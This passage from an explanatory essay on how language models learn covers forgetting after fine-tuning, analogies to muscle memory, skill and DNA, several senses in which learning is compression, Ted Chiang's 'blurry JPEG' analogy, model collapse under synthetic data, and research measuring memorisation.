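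Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) argues that when a model gets worse at an old task after learning a new one, it has often kept the relevant knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it to that task. A test of whether a network has forgotten something should therefore include retraining it as well as asking it questions.

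Muscles, skills and networks can all show savings, meaning faster gains the second time, but the head start in a muscle is less specific. The mice in the 2013 experiment gained extra nuclei from steroids, and their muscles later grew faster under a mechanical load they had never experienced. The perceptron's leftover weight helps only with customers who care about price. The perceptron is more like a pianist relearning a half-forgotten piece, which is easier than learning a new one of the same difficulty.

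### Idle weights and overwritten weights

The muscle comparison fails once training has stopped, because a network's weights stay the same whether it is used heavily or left idle. What developers call "weight decay" is a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step of training, and it has no effect afterwards.

Training a network on something else can weaken an old ability. When fine-tuning on a new task badly damages performance on earlier ones, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The doubling network's move from 2 to 3 is an extreme case. Muscle tissue has no close equivalent, since taking up running doesn't take away the arms' ability to lift. Motor skills are a closer match. According to The Conversation, a pianist who learns one complex finger sequence and immediately switches to another may lose the first.

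Orhan measured how fast this happens to individual sentences. He trained a model with 6 billion weights three times on his blog sentences, then trained it further on sentences from news articles. At regular intervals, he gave it the first half of each blog sentence and checked how well it completed the rest. Recall fell steeply over the first ten updates to the weights and more slowly after that. Even after 100,000 updates, the model could complete some sentences almost perfectly. Recognition held up much better than recall, as one would expect if the later training had weakened many of the traces without removing them.

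Orhan compares this pattern to human long-term memory, which also fades quickly at first and then more slowly, with some memories seeming to last for good. But people forget over days and years, while the model forgot only as it learned from new examples. Orhan also chose the training settings that gave the best memory performance, so the figures may not apply to a model trained in the ordinary way.

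Forgetting also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In one, the model learned to imitate answers that the researchers supplied. In the other, called reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and training made the successful ones more likely. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had done less damage to the model's other abilities. The further the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values, the more it forgot. A model can therefore learn something new with little forgetting if its existing behaviour changes no more than necessary.

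### Strength, know-how or facts

Strength is general, so a person who has trained with a barbell can also lift a suitcase, and the muscle contains nothing specific to barbells. Training also gives language models general abilities, as the slope problems suggest, but their weights hold specific content too, including facts and, in some cases, long passages of books. A practised skill is more specific than strength, but it does not by itself supply facts such as the capital of France.

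Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, compare training a language model to practising a skill such as the piano, where repetition strengthens connections in the brain. They argue that reliance on procedural memory is the models' fundamental limit. On their account, models do well when the rules are stable and feedback is clear, as in fixing a common programming error, but badly when the rules shift and feedback is ambiguous, as when a customer leaves a shop's website without saying why. Wheeler and Jeunen, who both work for the company Aampe, propose adding separate modules to store facts about users and link them to outcomes, leaving the language model to write the text.

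They are right that a model in use doesn't remember earlier conversations unless something outside the network supplies them. They think fine-tuning on each user's history would be a poor substitute because it risks catastrophic forgetting. They mention a method that limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, but note that its success in Atari games doesn't show how well it would work where feedback is sparse and conditions keep changing.

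Wheeler and Jeunen's complaint is more convincing than their diagnosis that the models' knowledge is procedural. They accept that the models encode knowledge, and object that it lacks an explicit structure, with no separate entry for each fact. That may be a weakness, but it doesn't make the knowledge procedural. Ruis and colleagues' results on factual questions also fit badly with a system that has only know-how.

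Procedural memory in people also doesn't have the limit that Wheeler and Jeunen describe. It keeps learning through use, even without episodic memory. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still got better at drawing from a mirror over several days, although he didn't remember having practised. By contrast, a chatbot can state many facts, but its weights are fixed during use, so a thousand conversations don't make it more skilled. Fixed weights would be just as limiting if they held only facts.

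In *Knowledge and memory*, the writer Robin Sloan (2025) calls a model's weights "closer to DNA, an inheritance", and rejects comparisons with memory and practice. He finds the weights impressive in the way an embryo's development is, rather than in the way the basketball player Steph Curry's three-point shots are. When Sloan asked the chatbot Claude about a programming library, it invented three commands in a row. He says he would have guessed the same commands, but would have known he was guessing because he had no sense of ever having learned them. He compares the text a model receives while in use to a scratchpad in a hotel room, full of notes that you don't remember writing.

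A model's weights are more like DNA than like muscle or skill in several ways. Like genes, they don't weaken with disuse or improve with use. Everyone who talks to a given model gets the same weights, as identical twins get the same genes. Training also shaped the weights before the conversation began, as evolution shaped a person's genes before birth.

The inheritance analogy works less well as an account of how the weights came about. In gradient descent, each change is calculated to reduce the error on particular examples, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and natural selection then favours some of them. A sentence can therefore leave a trace in the weights after a single exposure, while nothing that a person's ancestors read is in their genes. Developers can also keep training the model after its release, so its "inheritance" may change in a way that a living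 person's doesn't.

Sloan's point about guessing is only partly right. In Orhan's experiments, the probabilities that models assigned to sentences distinguished those they had seen from those they hadn't, so the weights can carry something like a sense of familiarity. But Orhan measured this from outside the model, by comparing its errors on two sentences. A chatbot would have to use such a signal while writing its answer, and for scattered facts from pre-training rather than sentences it had just seen. Sloan expects invented answers to remain a serious problem until a model has experiences of its own to remember. But a model that learned to recognise when it knew little about a subject could avoid many of them without remembering anything about how it had learned.

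## In what exact sense is learning compression?

Compression, unlike muscle memory, has a unit of measurement, the bit. Researchers can measure how many bits a model saves when it shortens a text, and they have proved theorems about these savings. But "learning is compression" may mean any of three things: that a model which predicts a text well can also shorten it, that the best explanation of some data is the one with the shortest total description, or that a trained network discards whatever in its input doesn't help with the answer. Each claim is about shortening a different thing, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

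### Good predictions make short files

If a model gives an event the probability p, recording that the event happened takes −log₂ p bits, which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to get down to p. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The tokens take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the whole text takes 6. A worse model that gives each token a probability of 1/16 uses 4 bits per token, or 12 in all.

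Arithmetic coding is a method that produces files of almost exactly this length. It turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1, and each token narrows down where the number can lie:

1. The computer divides the line from 0 to 1 into strips, one for every possible first token, each as wide as the token's probability. The actual first token has a probability of 1/2, and its strip might run from 0 to 32/64.
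2. The computer divides that strip among the possible second tokens in the same way. The actual one gets a quarter of it, perhaps from 16/64 to 24/64.
3. The third token gets an eighth of that, perhaps from 21/64 to 22/64.

In binary, 21/64 is 0.010101. Every number that starts with those six digits lies in the final strip, so the file is 010101. To restore the text, another computer runs the same model, works out the same strips, and checks at each step which one contains the number. The strips seldom line up with binary digits this neatly, but the mismatch adds at most two bits to the file, however long the text is. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless method can use fewer bits on average than the minimum set by the true probabilities.

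The error that training reduces in a language model is this same code length, so training on a text reduces the number of bits needed to record it. Here the word "compression" is literally correct. The file shrinks, but the weights take up as much room after training as before, and nobody can decode the file without them.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights whose training data was mainly text. They used it to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia articles, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. For comparison, they ran gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and PNG and FLAC, the usual lossless formats for images and sound. They also trained a small network of 3.2 million weights on Wikipedia alone. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

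| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

In the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compresses images to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for FLAC. The paper's other figures for Chinchilla are less favorable, but it still beats both formats.

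The last row looks absurd because Chinchilla's weights, at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes, and all of them are needed to restore the files. The weights stay the same size however much data is compressed, so a large enough archive would still save space overall. At the rate in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 270 gigabytes of images before the weights and compressed files together were smaller than the originals, and about 1.3 terabytes before they were smaller than the PNG versions. The small network's weights take up only about 6 megabytes, and even counting them, it compresses Wikipedia to 17.7% of its original size, much smaller than gzip does. On images and speech, it more than doubles the size of the data because each bad prediction adds extra bits.

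Chinchilla, a text model, can compress speech because it picks up the patterns of a recording from the part already in its context. Delétang and colleagues found that compression improved as each piece of data went on, and they consider it possible but unlikely that some of the images or recordings had reached the training data as text. So a model can compress data very well without ever having stored it in its weights.

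The equivalence also means that a compressor can be used to make predictions. It gives short codes to some continuations and long codes to others, and these lengths can be converted back into probabilities. When the researchers used gzip in this way to complete half-finished photographs, the results were very noisy.

### The shortest total description

Anyone who sends a compressed file to a person without the model has to send the model too. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978, uses this total cost to choose between explanations. The best model is the one that minimises

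L(model) + L(data given model)

where L(model) is the number of bits that describe the model, and L(data given model) is the number that describe the data to somebody who already has the model. This is called a two-part code.

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code based on that proportion uses 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 bits for each 1, or about 7,220 bits in total. So a statistical tendency also makes data compressible, but less so than an exact rule does.

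The doubling rule shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose we record the outputs for 100 known inputs, at 10 bits per output. A plain list takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "double it" takes 20 bits to describe and every output obeys it, the total is 20 bits. If one output breaks the rule, we need 7 more bits to identify it and 10 to record its value, for a total of 37. If we ignore the few bits needed to state the number of exceptions, the plain list becomes shorter once there are 58 exceptions.

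The amount of data also matters. For the three examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 7), a list takes 30 bits, while the doubling rule takes 20 and its exception another 12, or 32 in total. The list is shorter, so two cases of doubling are too few to justify the rule here.

Short descriptions favour generalisation because there are few of them. Only about two million rules can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong in one case out of ten has a 0.9³⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 in 100 trillion, of getting 300 random examples right. Even if all two million short rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would get all 300 right is less than 1 in 25 million. So when a rule this short fits all 300 examples, we can be confident that it will be right on more than nine in ten new cases. We can't have that confidence in a 300-bit rule, because it could be a list of 300 yes-or-no answers.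 The argument assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and that we chose the language for describing rules before we saw the data.

The main dispute is over that choice of language. The most general option is a programming language. The length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. The digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity, even though they look random, because a short program can print as many of them as you like. In general, Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, because no program can find this length for every set of data.

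The length also depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. This difference hardly matters for a long sequence, but for a short one it can determine whether the rule or the list is shorter. In a language with a 3-bit command for doubling, encoding the three examples above with the rule would take 3 + 12 = 15 bits, which is shorter than the list. With 100 outputs, the rule is shorter in either language.

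Grünwald accepts that the two-part version risks becoming arbitrary. A later version avoids the problem by measuring how many distinguishable patterns a whole family of models can fit, but it applies only under certain conditions. He also defends the preference for simple models against the common objection that they are no good for a complex world. He sees the preference as a strategy for small samples, not a belief about the world. As data accumulate, the principle selects more complex models.

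*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical critique of attempts to find a universal method of learning from data, raises a harder objection. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so every predictor favours simple answers in some sense. Saying that networks generalise because they favour simplicity therefore explains nothing until somebody specifies the measure. The critique discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who used a Lempel-Ziv-type compression algorithm to measure simplicity and found that networks are biased towards functions that are simple by that measure, even before training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that real-world data tend to be simple in a similar way. If both findings hold, networks generalise because their bias happens to suit the world, which is an empirical matter.

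### Networks with weights to spare

Large networks look like a counterexample to all this. A description of 140 gigabytes is hardly short, and yet such models generalise well.

But the number of adjustable values is a poor measure of how complex a model is. Grünwald gives an example from psychology, where two formulas relate the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. One is y = axᵇ and the other is y = a ln(x + b), so each has two adjustable values. When researchers generated small samples from the second formula, with random noise, the first fitted better in 67% of trials because it can fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

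Most of the bits in a network's weights also turn out to be unnecessary, although ordinary file compression doesn't reveal this. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a network with 38 million of them and saved only 8%. Rounding the weights works much better. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used versions of the LLaMA models with 2 to 4 bits per weight in place of the usual 16. They then applied a more general form of the counting argument, which guarantees, with a small chance δ of failure, that

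error on new data ≤ error on training data + Δ √[(0.69 C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here C is roughly the compressed size of the model in bits, m is the number of examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors. Lotfi and colleagues counted each token, rather than each document, as an example, which required new mathematics because the tokens in a document depend on one another. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine of the 1.2 trillion tokens in their data. The penalty is then about a fifth of Δ, which is small enough for the guarantee to be informative.

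However, this guarantee shows only that the model predicts better than random guessing, which is already clear from using one. It also covers only contexts from the training data with a freshly drawn next token, not new contexts. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports tighter guarantees. It finds that the compressed size per weight falls as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion, so larger models have better guarantees.

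Lotfi and colleagues also found that when they compressed a model more heavily, it lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise structured patterns. The reason may be the same as in the list of outputs, where one description of the doubling rule served all 100 outputs but each exception needed 17 bits of its own.

Another way to count, called prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in step on each piece of data as it arrives. The receiver needs only the training program and the code for each piece, but must also repeat the entire training run. Large networks look far less wasteful by this method.

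None of this shows that training searches for the shortest description. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that there are ways of measuring a transformer's description length that come within a constant of the best possible, as the network's size grows without limit. They then gave small transformers the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. All of the networks below got every training example right:

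| How the network got its weights | Bits to describe it | Correct on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Training that also penalised description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand, then trained with the same penalty | 870 | 100% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A short solution existed that generalised perfectly, and the penalty favoured it by a factor of thousands, but training from random weights didn't reach it. Gradient descent may start in a different valley of the loss surface from the one that contains the shortest description.

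### Discarding what the answer doesn't need

The remaining claim concerns the values that the units in a network's middle layers take while it processes an input. Call the input X, these internal values Z, and the right answer Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. In 2000, the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, which is the aim of making

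I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

as small as possible. A good Z reveals little about the input but a lot about the answer, and β sets how much each bit about the answer is worth.

For example, let the input be a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and let the question be whether it is odd or even:

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Result with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 3 | 1 | 1 |
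| Whether it is odd | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether it is above 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is best to keep only whether the number is odd. If β were only 0.5, a bit about the answer would count for less than the bit about the number needed to get it, so it would be best to keep nothing.

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that training pushes networks towards this goal in two phases. In the fitting phase, Z gains information about the answer. In the much longer compression phase, Z loses information about the input, which they believed was why networks generalise. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported both phases in small networks in 2017. The result was surprising because discarding information does not in itself lower the training error. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), the theory implies that compressing Z by one bit reduces the error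 on new cases as much as doubling the training data would.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected that the compression phase depends on which fixed function the units apply. The early experiments used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns 1 and 2 into 0.76 and 0.96, which are easy to tell apart. If training makes the weight five times larger, the same inputs become 0.9999 and 1.0000, and a measurement that sorts values into bins will put both in the same bin. Information seems to be lost, but the network has only pushed its values to the end of the scale. Most modern networks use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and Saxe's team saw no compression phase with these functions.

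Saxe's team and another led by Ziv Goldfeld also questioned whether compression causes generalisation. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that they found some networks that generalise well without compressing and others that compress without generalising well. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), defenders of the theory replied that Saxe's team didn't know how to estimate mutual information. Later work mostly favoured the critics. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites one review that found the absence of compression more likely, and a study that found compression consistently only in the output layer. But *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that Saxe's results count against a universal compression phase, not against every role for compression.

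These experiments used networks far smaller than a language model. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at intervals during pre-training. For a language model, X is the text before a given point and Y is the text after it. In the versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, Z first gained information about the following text and then lost information about the preceding text, much as Tishby had predicted. The version with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum.

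The researchers also compared 47 finished models from six families. They divided I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z) to measure how efficiently each model retained relevant information. This ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, but only 0.07 with how well the models followed precise instructions. A different measure, of how far Z separates answers that people preferred from answers they rejected, correlated more strongly with the average score, at 0.76.

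To get these numbers, Conklin and colleagues had to make several approximations:

- Most long contexts occur only once, so they used between one and four tokens on each side instead of the full text.
- They treated the internal values as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and recorded only its direction, relative to 100 random reference directions.
- They used 10,000 samples of web text, and say that their estimates are useful for comparing models but needn't match the true values.
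- They couldn't compute the true optimum for such large vocabularies, so they used the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), which is a looser limit.

Some of the four-token estimates fell on the wrong side of that line, which is impossible for correct values. The researchers attributed this to sparse data. Since they used the same method throughout, the change during training is more believable than the claim that the models end up "optimally" compressed.

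The pattern isn't universal either. In Pythia, an older family of models, one with 6.9 billion weights was still in the first phase late in training, while one with 1.4 billion had begun to compress on the same data. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model needed more training, which is plausible, since Pythia was trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo2. The correlation with benchmark scores doesn't show that compression makes a model better, because a developer's skill might account for both the compression and the scores.

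The title *Learning is Forgetting* is also easy to misread. The larger models "forget" part of the text they are processing, and the experiment didn't measure how much of the training data remained in their weights. A network can discard information about its input without losing what it memorised in training. For example, a network that checks only whether its input is 3, and outputs 7 if so, discards nearly everything about the input but still stores the memorised pair (3, 7).

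### From the weights back to the data

Each of the three claims has a theorem behind it and a question that only experiments can answer:

| What gets shorter | Theorem | Empirical question |
|---|---|---|
| A file that records a text, for somebody who has the model | A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits | How well does the model predict this text? |
| The model and the data, taken together | A short enough model that fits enough data will very probably generalise | Does training find a short model? |
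| What the middle layers reveal about the current input | Z can't reveal more about the answer than about the input | Does training discard what the answer doesn't need? |

None of these theorems lets anyone restore the training data from the weights alone. With arithmetic coding, recovering the data requires the compressed file as well as the model. The two-part code has a second part because the model doesn't determine the data. The information bottleneck is about the current input rather than the training data, and later layers can't recover what an earlier layer discards.

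Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, take a stronger view. They treat the weights as a compressed version of the whole training set, and the user's prompt as the key that unpacks it. Their example is Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 17 bits per token, the data come to 255 trillion bits, while the weights come to 1.1 trillion at 16 bits each. (The paper prints both totals a million times too large, but the ratio of about 230 to 1 is right.)

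They offer this ratio as a sign of how strongly training compresses, but it is better evidence that most of the text isn't in the weights. The weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token, while Chinchilla needed about 0.66 bits per character to compress Wikipedia, even using its weights. A lossless copy of the training set could fit only if nearly all of it were repetition. Franceschelli and colleagues allow for this by saying that training compresses some examples with more loss than others. This claim can't be refuted, because "lossy" sets no limit on the loss. A page that leaves only a slight effect on the model's grammar still counts as lossily compressed, even though nobody could recover it.

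Code length is also more useful than an average for judging a particular passage. The fewer bits a passage takes to encode with the model, the less information anyone needs besides the weights to restore it. Franceschelli and colleagues tested Llama 3 on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2 and each of the next three words more than 0.9. Those four words take less than 2.8 bits in total, compared with 68 at 17 bits per word. No rule of English would make such a sentence likely, so the model has almost certainly memorised it. Whether a model as a whole is a "blurry JPEG" of the web, as the writer Ted Chiang put it, depends on how much of its training text it has memorised in this way, which no theorem about compression can determine.

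## Is a trained model a blurry copy of its data?

The best-known version of the compression analogy comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* by Chiang (2023), a science-fiction writer. It compares language models to a photocopier that changed numbers on a page it copied. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three labels read 14.13. The photocopier compressed each scan before printing it. To save space, it stored only one patch from each group of similar patches and printed it in place of the others, and it had treated the three labels as the same.

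The copier printed readable digits that were wrong. If it had blurred them, the workers would have known not to trust them.

Chiang then asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet for good. They want to keep a copy of all its text, but their server has only a hundredth of the space needed. Lossless compression can't shrink the text that far, so they write a program that stores statistical regularities of the text instead of the words. They can no longer search for a quotation, but they can ask a question and get the gist of what the web said. Chiang thinks this sounds a lot like ChatGPT.

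On this view, a chatbot's false statements are compression artefacts, like the wrong room sizes. A program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it must fill many gaps with invented text, which is hard to spot because it is as fluent as the rest. Chiang argues that ChatGPT rewords its source material because it can't quote it exactly, and that this rewording makes it seem to understand, like a student who explains a lesson in their own words instead of reciting it. If it answered every question with an exact quotation from a web page, people would regard it as only a slightly better search engine.

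### Sums without carrying

Chiang allows that compression can involve understanding. He mentions the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for losslessly compressing a particular gigabyte of Wikipedia into less space than the previous winner. Its founder, Marcus Hutter, believes the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang's own example is a file containing a million worked sums. The best way to compress it would be to write a calculator program, which could restore every sum in the file and also do new ones.

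Chiang argues that GPT-3, the model OpenAI built ChatGPT from, had not understood arithmetic by this standard. It could nearly always add or subtract two-digit numbers, but with five-digit numbers it was right only 10% of the time. Its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1.

We can check this explanation for addition by hand. Two random digits add up to 9 or less in 55 cases out of 100. A program that adds each column correctly but never carries will therefore get about 55% of two-digit sums right, since only a carry from the units column can make its answer wrong. With five digits, a carry from any of four columns can do so, and the program's accuracy falls to 0.55⁴, or about 9%. That is close to Chiang's figure for five digits but far below his figure for two. GPT-3 must have used some other method for short sums, such as carrying the 1 or recalling the answer, that did not extend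 to longer ones.

GPT-3 also dates from 2020, and later models are much better at arithmetic. Nothing about networks in general prevents them from learning it. Liu and Lu's small networks had a general rule for clock arithmetic in their weights, so by Chiang's reasoning they had compressed their sums much as someone who understood arithmetic would. Whether a large model has done the same has to be checked separately for each subject, including economics, which Chiang also discusses.

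### The copier is a better analogy than the JPEG

Chiang says that lossy programs often fill a gap by averaging what lies on either side of it. He thinks ChatGPT does something similar when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Averaging may be a fair description of how a model mixes two styles, but it's a poor description of how it fills in a missing fact. Suppose half the training texts date a bridge to 1912 and the other half to 1914. Training pushes the model towards giving each year a probability of about a half, and the computer then picks one. Averaging would give 1913, which appears in none of the texts. If the model makes a mistake, it puts a clean item in the wrong place, as the copier did.

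Comparing a chatbot to either machine doesn't explain why it answers at all when the detail has been lost. A copier has to print something in every part of the page, but a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. Lost detail therefore explains why a model can't recall something, but not why it confidently makes up an answer. Some false statements aren't copying artefacts at all, since even a perfect copy of the web would repeat the web's mistakes.

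### Orange juice and colour names

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied to Chiang a week later in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He suggested thinking of everything people have written as a random sample of what they could have written. In his analogy, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate. To generate text, the model adds randomness back and produces another version that needn't match the original.

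Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe what any good encyclopedia article about a certain town must contain, and another 500 to record which of the many good wordings the actual article uses. A lossless copy needs all 1,500 bits, while Fortnow's concentrate keeps only the first 1,000.

The two analogies differ over what counts as an error. A JPEG approximates one particular picture, so any difference from that picture is an error. On Fortnow's account, new wording is not an error, but a wrong population figure is, because no good article would contain it. He accepts that no program can find the ideal description in every case, so he expects models to make mistakes.

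A commenter objected that Chiang's analogy still works if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the text and not its exact words. That seems right, but both analogies assume that compression keeps the knowledge and discards the wording. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, because an unexpected adjective adds as much to the error as an equally unexpected date. A model may retain the exact wording of a famous speech but lose the population of a small town.

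In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman addresses a different part of Chiang's argument. Yetman argues that models form representations, which are internal states that carry information about something and help the model deal with it reliably, as a map helps a driver. Compression may be how these states arise, Yetman argues, even though a model that only compressed text might seem not to need them. For example, drawing a map is a good way to store a thousand routes across a city in very little space.

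Yetman cites a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a language model sixty colour names with their numerical codes, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. Patel and Pavlick then shifted all the pairings together, so that the codes went with different names but the colours kept their relative positions. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The web is unlikely to contain the shifted pairings, so the model was probably using relations among the colours rather than recalling codes it had seen.

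A score of 36% is still consistent with a lot of blur, and Yetman takes no position on whether representations amount to understanding. But if compression can produce something like a map, Chiang can't conclude that a model has only a superficial grasp of its data just because it compresses them.

### Copies of copies

Chiang proposed his own test of the analogy. Each time someone resaves a JPEG, it picks up more artefacts, so if ChatGPT's output is a lossy copy of the web, it should be poor training data for the next model. Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep such text out of GPT-4's training data. He added that if models ever produced output as good as their input, the analogy would no longer apply.

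OpenAI hasn't published a list of what it trained GPT-4 on, so outsiders can't check the prediction directly. Research on model collapse at first seemed to support the reasoning behind the prediction. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The later models became worse at predicting real text, and rare material tended to disappear first.

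Chance alone can produce this effect, even if the model copies frequencies perfectly. Suppose a text of 10,000 words contains the word "ocelot" once. A model learns the exact frequency of every word and writes a new text of the same length by drawing each word at random with those frequencies. The probability that "ocelot" is missing from the new text is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a model trained on a text without the word can't learn it. If each model trains only on the text written by the one before, the probability that the word has disappeared is about 73% by the fifth new text and about 84% by the tenth.

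But "ocelot" stays in the data if every model trains on the original text as well as on everything written since. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports a similar result with real models. When synthetic data (text produced by models) was added to the real data instead of replacing it, the error stopped growing from one generation to the next.

Developers have since begun to train models regularly on synthetic data. Microsoft trained Phi-4, announced in December 2024, largely on synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests, so the analogy fails here by Chiang's own criterion.

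Training on synthetic data can work because developers check a model's output before feeding it back. They can run code to see if it works, or compare a solution with a known answer, and discard the failures. Each check adds information that wasn't in the model's output, while a photocopier receives only the previous copy. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of information. The success of synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of how faithfully a model's unchecked output reflects the web.

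### Random labels and rare birds

Models do store the words of some passages, although Chiang wrote that a search of his imaginary server for a quotation would never find an exact match, "because the words aren't what's being stored". Cooper and Grimmelmann print part of a *New York Times* investigation into taxi licences beside the text that GPT-4 produced when given the preceding words. The paragraphs are the same apart from small changes, such as "yellow cabs" for "signature yellow cabs". A passage like this is hardly blurred, though Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that much of what models do is generalise from large amounts of data.

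Networks can memorise data that contain no regularity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced the labels with random ones. Standard image networks learned to give every photograph its assigned label. They did no better than chance on new photographs, but the same kinds of network generalised well when trained on the true labels. Evidently, being able to memorise everything doesn't stop a network from learning a regularity when there is one. Yetman cites later work by the same team as evidence that networks sometimes just look up an answer.

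However, the amount stored was small. Recording one of ten equally likely labels takes about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels come to about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. The experiment shows that the networks memorised the labels, but not that anyone could recover the pictures from the networks.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorising labels can also help a network to generalise, because real data contain many rare cases. Suppose 10,000 bird photographs are taken at random in a world where 1,000 rare species each account for one photograph in 10,000. Some of these species will be missing from the set and others will appear several times, but about 368 will appear exactly once. A network that treats single examples as noise will misidentify those species from then on, and they make up about 3.7% of new photographs. A network that memorises the label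 of each single example may recognise the next bird of that species by its likeness to the first. It will also memorise wrong labels, because a single mislabelled photograph looks the same as the only example of a rare species.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the rare bird is a passage that people quote. A model that has memorised the first line of a famous novel will predict that line better wherever it appears again. Memorising the rest of the novel would help less, since few new texts quote a whole novel. If a model does memorise the rest, the likelier cause is that the book, or long pieces of it, appears many times in the training data.

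### How much fits in the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in bits. They compared each trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, usually a larger model trained on much more text. If a sentence takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model and 15 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 45 bits of it. Under this definition, a correct answer to a sum doesn't count as memorised if the reference model can also compute it.

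"How much do language models memorize?" estimates the most that a model can memorise by training small transformers on random strings of tokens, for which general knowledge is useless. As the sets of strings grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Using 32 bits of precision for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. With ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less and relied more on patterns that many passages shared.

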